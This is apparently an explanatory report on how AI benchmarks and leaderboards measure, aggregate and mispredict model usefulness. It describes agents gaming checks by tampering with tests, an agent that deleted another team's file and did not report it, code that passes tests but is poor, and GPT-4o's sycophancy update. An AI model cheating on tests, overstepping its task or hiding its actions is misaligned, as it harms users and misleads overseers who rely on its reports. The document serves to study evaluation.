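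Unreliability can also depend on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analyses that involve several decisions. On the 48 tasks in its "go" category, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in at least one attempt on 26 tasks, but in all three attempts on only 15. Its result on the other 11 depended on the attempt. It never succeeded on the 18 "divert" tasks, and 11 of the 13 agents did not solve a single one of them on all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 varied more on "go" tasks than on "stop" tasks, while GLM-5.3-Flash varied more on "stop" tasks. You couldn't see this difference from one reliability score per agent, just as you can't see differences between languages from one accuracy score.

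*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also compares results task by task, with and without a change, to test whether the change makes an agent that operates a computer more reliable. It uses McNemar's test to compare whether the agent solves each task on every attempt. It also uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the number of successes on each task, which can detect an improvement from one success to two even if the agent still fails some attempts. The average score could stay the same while the agent became reliable on some tasks and started failing others, and the task-by-task results would show which tasks changed.

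*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of outcome between attempts from consistency in the steps an agent takes and in the computing time and money it uses. Two agents can complete the same tasks equally often, but one may follow the same familiar steps each time while the other takes new steps that somebody has to audit.

### Tasks that only look finished

An agent may also appear to succeed by cheating. Many benchmarks for agents check the result automatically, for example by running tests on a program. An agent that tampers with the tests can pass without writing a working program. Suppose two agents each pass the checks on 80 of 100 tasks, but one cheated on 1 of the 80 and the other on 40. They get the same score, although the first completed 79 tasks without cheating and the second completed 40.

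Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

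Cheating rates varied widely among 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These models don't all score equally on tests of ability, so the comparison doesn't show how much cheating varies among equally able models. But the rates vary too much to ignore when comparing agents by the number of tasks they appear to finish. The rates also apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent may cheat more or less often in everyday work.

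The cheating rate is also an aggregate score. A rate of 8.0% could mean that a model cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. In the first case, every user has to watch for cheating, while in the second, people could avoid most of the danger by not giving the model those two kinds of task. Severity matters too, since deleting another team's file is worse than taking a harmless shortcut.

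In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues proposed in *Science* that AI researchers break down their results by the features of the test cases and publish the results for each case. Other people could then check for patterns the original researchers had not thought of. The study of leaderboards that found so many shared errors depended on case-by-case results, and so does any paired comparison between models that different teams have tested.

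Gray Swan keeps its test items private for a good reason: new models trained on them could score well by remembering them. But developers of private tests can give each item a number and publish every model's result on it, along with a broad label such as "shared files" or "software tests" and a grade for severity. Without seeing the questions, outsiders could then calculate how often two models differ and whether a rate of 8.0% comes from two scenarios or all 25.

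## Does the way results are combined decide which AI model ranks first?

The rule for combining results can decide which AI model ranks first whenever no model leads on every benchmark. Here are two invented models and their scores on three benchmarks:

| | Coding | Law | Translation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 66 | 62 | 62 | 63.3 |

Model A has the higher mean score, but model B wins two of the three benchmarks. Two leaderboards with the same scores will therefore rank different models first if one averages the scores and the other counts wins.

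### What each rule assumes about the user

Taking the mean gives every benchmark equal weight, so a point on one counts as much as a point on any other. That suits someone who divides their work evenly across the subjects tested and would give up ten points in law for ten in coding. But Zhang and Hardt (2024) warn in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that when points are much easier to gain on one benchmark than on another, an average rewards progress on the easier one more.

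A weighted index lets the benchmarks count unequally. Suppose coding makes up a share $w$ of a user's work, and law and translation split the rest evenly. A's lead in points is then

$$24w - 2(1-w) = 26w - 2$$

which is positive if $w$ is above 1/13, or about 8%. A translator who spends 5% of the time on coding would do better with B, by 0.7 points. A programmer who spends 60% of the time on it would do better with A, by 13.6 points. Users who don't know their weights should lean towards A, because wrongly choosing A costs at most two points, while wrongly choosing B can cost 24.

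Mean win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins against every opponent on every benchmark. HELM, a large suite of language-model benchmarks, uses this measure. Mean win rate avoids comparing points across benchmarks, but it doesn't account for the size of each win, so B's two narrow wins outweigh A's 24-point lead in coding.

A model's win rate also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Suppose A's developer enters two slightly weaker versions of A, one scoring 88, 58 and 58 and the other 86, 57 and 57. A beats both on all three scores and now wins 7 of its 9 comparisons. B loses to both in coding and wins 6 of 9. A moves into first place, although neither A nor B has changed. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Perlitz and colleagues described this trick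 in 2024.

Pairwise ratings, such as the Elo ratings of chess players, also start from wins and losses. The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a strength $\theta$ and assumes that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

The Bradley-Terry method then finds the strengths that best fit the results. On the usual Elo scale, a model 100 points ahead of another wins about 64% of their comparisons. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, shows that Bradley-Terry ranks models in the same order as mean win rate or average rank if every model takes every task. It is more useful when models face different opponents, because it gives more credit for beating a strong one. If the results are people's votes, the ratings suit users who ask similar questions to the voters and like similar answers.

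A leaderboard could instead compare each pair of models separately and count the one that wins on more tasks as better. Other models then can't affect the result for that pair, but there may be no overall winner. In a nine-task example from Zhang and Hardt, the first model beats the second on six tasks, the second beats the third on seven, and the third beats the first on five.

Some such flaw is unavoidable in any rule that uses only each task's ranking of the models. Zhang and Hardt show this by adapting Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. No such rule can at once work for every possible set of rankings, place one model above another whenever it ranks higher on every task, prevent a single task from always determining the result, and keep the order of two models independent of the others. But the theorem doesn't show how often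 these requirements conflict, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds many realistic cases in which pairwise majorities produce a consistent ranking.

### How far real rankings can move

Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that average their scores. In each task, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models without changing their expected order, so it amounts to giving the task less weight. In the invented example, randomising more than five-sixths of the coding answers would put B ahead on the mean. They then used a computer to search for the mix of random answers across tasks that would change the overall ranking most.

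On the Open LLM Leaderboard, with six varied tasks and 100 models, the search reversed the order of 54% of pairs and moved one model about 85 places. On SuperGLUE, a language benchmark whose eight tasks rank models much more similarly, it reversed only 12% of pairs. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked models, the less stable the overall ranking was, with a correlation of 0.96.

Part of that trade-off is built in, since no weights can change the ranking if every task puts the models in the same order. The search also allowed extreme weights, with one task counting for about a hundredth as much as another. The result for milder weights is more worrying, because two sensible users could easily disagree by a factor of two about how much a task matters. Even when no task could have less than half the weight of another, 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard switched order and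 one model moved about 45 places.

For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and checked how adding weaker ones changed their order. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by half the length of the top-fifth list or more. For the seven image-generator benchmarks, that could mean a move of only two places, because each had 26 models and the top fifth was about five.

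Win rates are harder to manipulate by training on the test. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put it first, assuming that this training makes it the best at those tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks needed under the mean | Tasks needed under mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
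| BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 | 22 |
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 | 44.5 |

When scores are averaged, one very large gain can make up for many small losses, whereas a win rate counts every win equally, whatever its size. The figures are medians over all the models, including poor ones, so a model already in second place might need far fewer tasks. Win rates can still be manipulated by entering weaker copies of a model.

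Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. That offers little protection in practice, because a computer can check all of the roughly 17 million possible subsets of 24 tasks.

### Error bars and paired tests

A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

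$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the law benchmark has 500 questions. The standard error of A's 60% is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 500, or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% error bar extends about two standard errors either way, from 56% to 64%, which includes B's 62%.

With 500 questions in each benchmark, and a separate sample for each model, the standard error of the difference between the models' law scores would be 3.1 points. If B really is two points better at law, A would still score higher on about a quarter of new tests of this size. The same is true of translation, so B would win both benchmarks only about 55% of the time. A's lead on the mean is much more secure, at 6.7 points with a standard error of 1.7. Counting wins ignores margins, so it gives more weight to two results that could be luck than to one that is very unlikely to be.

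A paired test such as McNemar's, which compares the models question by question, is more precise. If only A is right on 20 of the 500 law questions and only B is right on 30, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points instead of 3.1. B's lead in law is only 1.4 standard errors, so confirming it would take more questions. Both calculations treat the questions as independent. Ten questions about the same court case give less information than ten about different cases, and ignoring this makes the error bars too short.

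### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by votes from the public. Visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader:

| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share removed |
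|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena (web programming) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, which ranked second, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected results have a large effect on a Bradley-Terry rating, so losing to a much weaker model lowers it a lot. Without those two losses, GPT-4-1106-preview overtook another version of GPT-4.

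Removing two votes at random would almost never change which model ranks first. Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes, and their result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. Error bars would reveal most such ties, though perhaps not all. In some arenas, one model was the sole leader even after allowing for error bars, but lost that status when a few votes were removed.

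MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges helped. But it compares only six models, and their scores may just be further apart.

Arena now shows, beside each model's rank, the range of ranks it could hold once all the models' error bars are considered, which makes ties easier to see. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose error bars lie entirely above its own. If three models have error bars of 1490–1510, 1485–1505 and 1450–1470, the first two could each be first or second, and the third is clearly third.

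### Publishing only the best score

Error bars also don't account for developers choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had privately tested several versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

Suppose a developer tests several equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of ten points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best one will on average be too high by this much:

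| Versions tested | Average gain from luck (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a model on Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the error bars overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. Arena is right that the gap is noise, since it is only about 1.1 standard errors, but the reply doesn't address the complaint that a developer who published only the higher score would have gained several places through that noise.

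Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be real. Arena argued that helping developers find their best model is a good thing, which is true if the chosen version is better, but choosing one that scored higher by chance improves only the ranking.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is what luck alone would produce if the standard error were about five points.

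Arena added that the gain fades as new votes arrive. New votes aren't selected for being favourable, so once a model has as many new votes as old ones, the excess in its score due to luck should be about half as large. This deals well with luck, but it doesn't correct for a developer tailoring its model to the voters. Arena's operators said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was customised to optimise for human preference.

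Singh and colleagues found evidence that such tailoring works. Training a model on data from Arena raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could differ. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

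As of April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several private versions of a model. If a developer tested a model before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had asked for. But it has not adopted their main recommendation, to publish the score of every version tested, so outsiders can't tell how many versions a developer tried before getting a good score.

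Arena also corrects for some biases in its votes. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry model for each bias.

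### The same model in two setups

Even with a fixed rule for combining results and plenty of questions, the ranking can depend on the software that connects a model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a model has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses two setups. In the standard setup, only the notes a model saves carry forward. The adapted setup uses features from the model's developer that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

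| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He gives Claude's 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Claude's 97.7% is from ARC Prize's *Results*. It is so far above 79% that it almost certainly comes from an adapted setup too.

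Claude Fable 5.2 appears to lead GPT-6.2 Astra by about nine points in the standard setup and trail it by about two in the adapted one. ARC Prize reports both results because the standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. The adapted result is more relevant to customers who use those tools. Customers who connect a model to simple software of their own may get something closer to the standard result.

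The setup also affects how much reasoning effort matters. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort ARC Prize selected. In the adapted setup, it never scored below 96.7%.

Comparing scores from different setups can exaggerate progress. The Decoder reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the standard setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the gain from keeping the reasoning and condensing old material. Comparing the 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% therefore credits the newer model with the effect of those settings. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

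### The case for a single ranking

With so many ways to change a ranking, it may seem more honest to publish only a table of separate scores. But developers can easily quote such a table selectively. Suppose five equally good models take 20 benchmarks, and each has a one-in-five chance of leading on any of them. The chance that a particular model leads on at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 99\%$$

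Almost every developer could therefore advertise a first place. A single ranking with a rule chosen in advance has only one.

A single ranking is also simple. Few people choosing a chatbot will study its scores in 57 subjects. Zhang and Hardt have doubts about combined rankings, but they acknowledge that separate benchmarks with conflicting results make it hard to measure progress consistently. Koren similarly defended the Netflix Prize as a common yardstick for everyone's ideas. Because models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, sensible rules for combining results will usually produce the same order when one model is much better than another.

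Developers can still quote results selectively if they choose the rule for combining them after seeing them. A's developer would quote the mean, and B's would count wins. Changing a rule for good reasons can also make results harder to compare. Until October 2026, one of Arena's scores for AI agents measured how quickly an agent recovered after a failed command, so an agent that never failed got no credit for it. Arena replaced this with the number of failures per command, and many models changed position. The new score measures reliability better, but a model that rose that month had not necessarily improved. Results from before and after the change will be comparable only once Arena rescores the old ones by the new rule, which it has promised to do.

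## How well do benchmark scores predict how useful an AI system is?

Benchmark scores predict large differences in usefulness much better than small ones. A model that scores far above another on many tests will usually also do better on tests left out of the average. But few studies have compared scores with what happens when people use what the models produce. In one that did, a nine-point lead on a coding benchmark made almost no difference to how much of the code was acceptable.

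### One factor behind many scores

The best evidence for aggregate scores is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The median for pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, and it was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

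To find out how much of this a single general factor could explain, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that they all have the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component. If $n$ benchmarks all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, its share of the total variance is

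$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

For 12 unrelated benchmarks, the share is one-twelfth, or 8%. If every correlation is 0.79, it is 81%.

Real results come close to this. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 entries on a leaderboard from July 2026, each with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Some entries were the same model with different reasoning settings. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The second component was no larger than you would expect from random numbers.

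In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for only about half the variance. That analysis used a different set of models and benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from those of similar models.

Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

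$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' scores link those tests. It put GPT-4 at 1.60, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, they would score about 31%, 73% and 79%. The current index uses 41 benchmarks and a different scale, with GPT-5 at 150.

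A general score can also predict results that it doesn't include. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, a plain average of the others explained 77% of the differences between models. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data.

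Those are good reasons to prefer a broad average to a single test when comparing models of very different ability. But a time horizon is also a test result, so neither study shows how much anyone benefits from using a higher-scoring model.

### Why the leading models are harder to separate

The general factor looks strongest when the comparison includes both weak and strong models. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is its general ability plus a strength or weakness specific to that benchmark. If general ability has a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$ across models and the specific part has one of $\sigma_s$, the correlation between two benchmarks is

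$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and strengths specific to each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5, the correlation between scores on two benchmarks is 0.8. If general ability has a standard deviation of only 2 points among the leading models, while their specific strengths still vary by 5, the correlation among those models is 0.14. Scores on one benchmark are then a poor guide to how the leading models rank on the other, even though neither benchmark has changed.

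A model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, which Epoch AI gives as one reason for caution about its own correlations. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the trend over time lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample of 96 is too small to rule out chance.

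When Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten leading models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their capability scale. The best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units equalled four or five months of progress. A model's strengths on particular tasks can easily outweigh a gap that small. Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their general scores predicted and lower on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that a model that is very capable in only one field may get a low score on the index.

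The reason scores rise together also matters. Epoch AI considers two explanations. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may work separately on many abilities because their customers want them all. Benchmark results would look much the same in both cases. But a high general score is reassuring for someone with an unusual task only in the first case, because in the second the model may not be good at the task unless its developer trained it on something similar. Epoch AI found weak evidence for the second explanation in a smaller component of the scores. This component mostly distinguished Claude models, which were good at agentic tasks but less so at vision and advanced mathematics, from OpenAI's models.

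### From passing tests to useful software

Software is a good place to compare scores with outcomes, because benchmarks check code automatically and developers keep detailed records of what happens to it. Developers propose changes to a shared program by submitting pull requests for others to review. In an open-source project, the maintainers decide whether to accept them.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, first studied this gap on a small scale in *Research Update* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, and its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the average time people had taken to do the tasks. The usual problems were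 missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four actual maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR counted 68% as a perfect result. Even after this adjustment, the share of tasks for which maintainers would accept the AI's code was 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score.

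The comparison between models is more informative than the overall gap, because a score could be too high for every model and still rank them correctly. Each model attempted 95 tasks:

| Model | Tasks on which its code passed the tests |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 (32%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 (54%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 (63%) |
| GPT-5 | 61 (64%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 (66%) |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers would accept much more of its code. Claude Opus 4 scored another nine points higher, but maintainers would accept hardly any more of its code, because it had mainly replaced code that failed the tests with code that passed but was badly written. GPT-5 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse. With 95 tasks, some of this could be chance, and all five models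 are now old. Still, the results fit the pattern in which only large gaps in scores predict the outcome.

Acceptance is also an incomplete measure. The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write them for one particular change, so they may reject a different but valid solution. METR found such a rejection on only one of the 27 tasks it checked.

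Accepted code may still never reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With every kind of tool included, commits (recorded changes to code) rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

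The comparison between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair, because only the 180% includes the most autonomous agents. According to Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers did not estimate how those agents affected releases, because the agents can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by 140%, which is still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

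Demirer and colleagues blame the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, which means that more of one hardly makes up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

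where $A$ is the amount of code and $H$ is human effort, both starting at 1. Multiplying the code by 2.4 raises output by 23%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A better coding model may therefore help a team very little until the team can review and release more code.

The number of releases doesn't show whether anyone uses the software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out important parts of the market, notably business software, which the company in the next study sells.

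*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper attributes a smaller increase, about 46%, to the use of AI. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

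The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise, which suggests that sudden failures did not become more common. But a change can be hard to maintain or contain an undiscovered fault without anyone reverting it. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so developers may have found fewer faults to undo. The number of pull requests measures how much code developers submitted, not its value to customers.

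Both studies measure the effect of using AI tools, not the effect of a higher benchmark score. Demirer et al. found that the gains followed the launches of major models, which suggests that better models helped. He et al. could not separate the effects of three Claude releases, even though developers had considered two of them large advances. In their test, a made-up release date appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

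### The update that passed its tests

A company can test a model on users and still release one that serves them badly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

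Before releasing a new version of its model, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, which it treated as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". It also ran safety evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test measured thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how people used the model. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the new version.

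Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The numbers it did have were favourable, and it released the update despite the testers' vague concerns because users had responded well.

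The release ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI thought that several changes had together made GPT-4o more sycophantic by weakening the main training reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

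That also helps explain why the A/B test missed the problem. The test measured the same kind of approval that training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both. Netflix's tests, which last for months and measure whether people keep subscribing, would be less vulnerable to this, though they have other problems.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy, said it would give more weight to expert testers, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. These are sensible changes, but the case doesn't show that testers' impressions are generally better than A/B tests, because OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

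### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists were the first to worry about it, because they can't observe qualities such as intelligence directly. A benchmark has the same problem if it is meant to measure "reasoning" or "safety". For example, GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning using school word problems, and a model gets a point for each correct final answer. If a model can get the right answers by remembering similar problems, its score overstates its reasoning.

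In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. A benchmark may also be valid even if its makers never checked.

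The review recommends precisely defining the quality to be measured, testing its parts separately and choosing questions that represent the whole range of tasks. For instance, questions from an exam that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle harder ones.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for. If they do, two benchmarks of the same ability should rank models more similarly than benchmarks of different abilities. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, they often did not. A strong general factor would produce this pattern, and it means that a high "reasoning" score may show little more than that a model is generally good.

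Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often correlated only weakly with one another. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, was more closely correlated with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This score is often the only bias result that companies report for new models, so a buyer could easily mistake a model that reasons better for one that is less biased.

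Improving a test's questions doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting performance on other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared four tests of common sense, and revised versions meant to fix their flaws, with eight other tasks, including working out what someone falsely believes and recognising sarcasm. Across 23 models, the revised tests predicted performance on these tasks no better than the originals did. Both versions predicted it best for false beliefs and for judging whether a series of physical events was possible, and poorly for sarcasm. Some of the tasks had very few questions. All of them were also tests, so even good predictions would be little evidence of how useful a model is day to day.

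Zhu proposes that the makers of a new benchmark check whether it forms a separate factor, and whether several factors drawn from the other benchmarks predict it better than a single average does. The four benchmarks of professional work did not form a separate factor. Three factors drawn from the other benchmarks explained 81% of the differences between models, compared with 77% for the average, but this advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. A general score therefore captures most, but not quite all, of what these benchmarks measure.

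### Checking a score against outcomes

To test whether benchmark scores predict usefulness, you need scores and outcomes for many systems. The outcome should be something users care about, such as how often they finish a job correctly, and the people measuring it shouldn't know the scores. Users should be assigned to systems at random, because otherwise the best programmers might all choose the same model and make it look more useful than it is. You can then check whether systems with higher scores have better outcomes, and how much better.

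The check has to cover gaps of the size in question. Suppose that outcomes improve by $b$ points for each point on a benchmark, and that individual systems typically do better or worse than this trend by $s$ points. If two systems are $d$ points apart on the benchmark, the chance that the one with the higher score also has the better outcome is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b\,d}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. Here are the results for an invented benchmark with $b = 0.5$ and $s = 4$:

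| Gap in scores (points) | Average gap in outcomes (points) | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 54% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 67% |
| 10 | 5 | 81% |
| 20 | 10 | 96% |

If the systems' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, this benchmark explains 78% of the variation in outcomes. Most researchers would call that an excellent proxy, but when two systems are one point apart, the higher-scoring one has the better outcome only slightly more than half the time.

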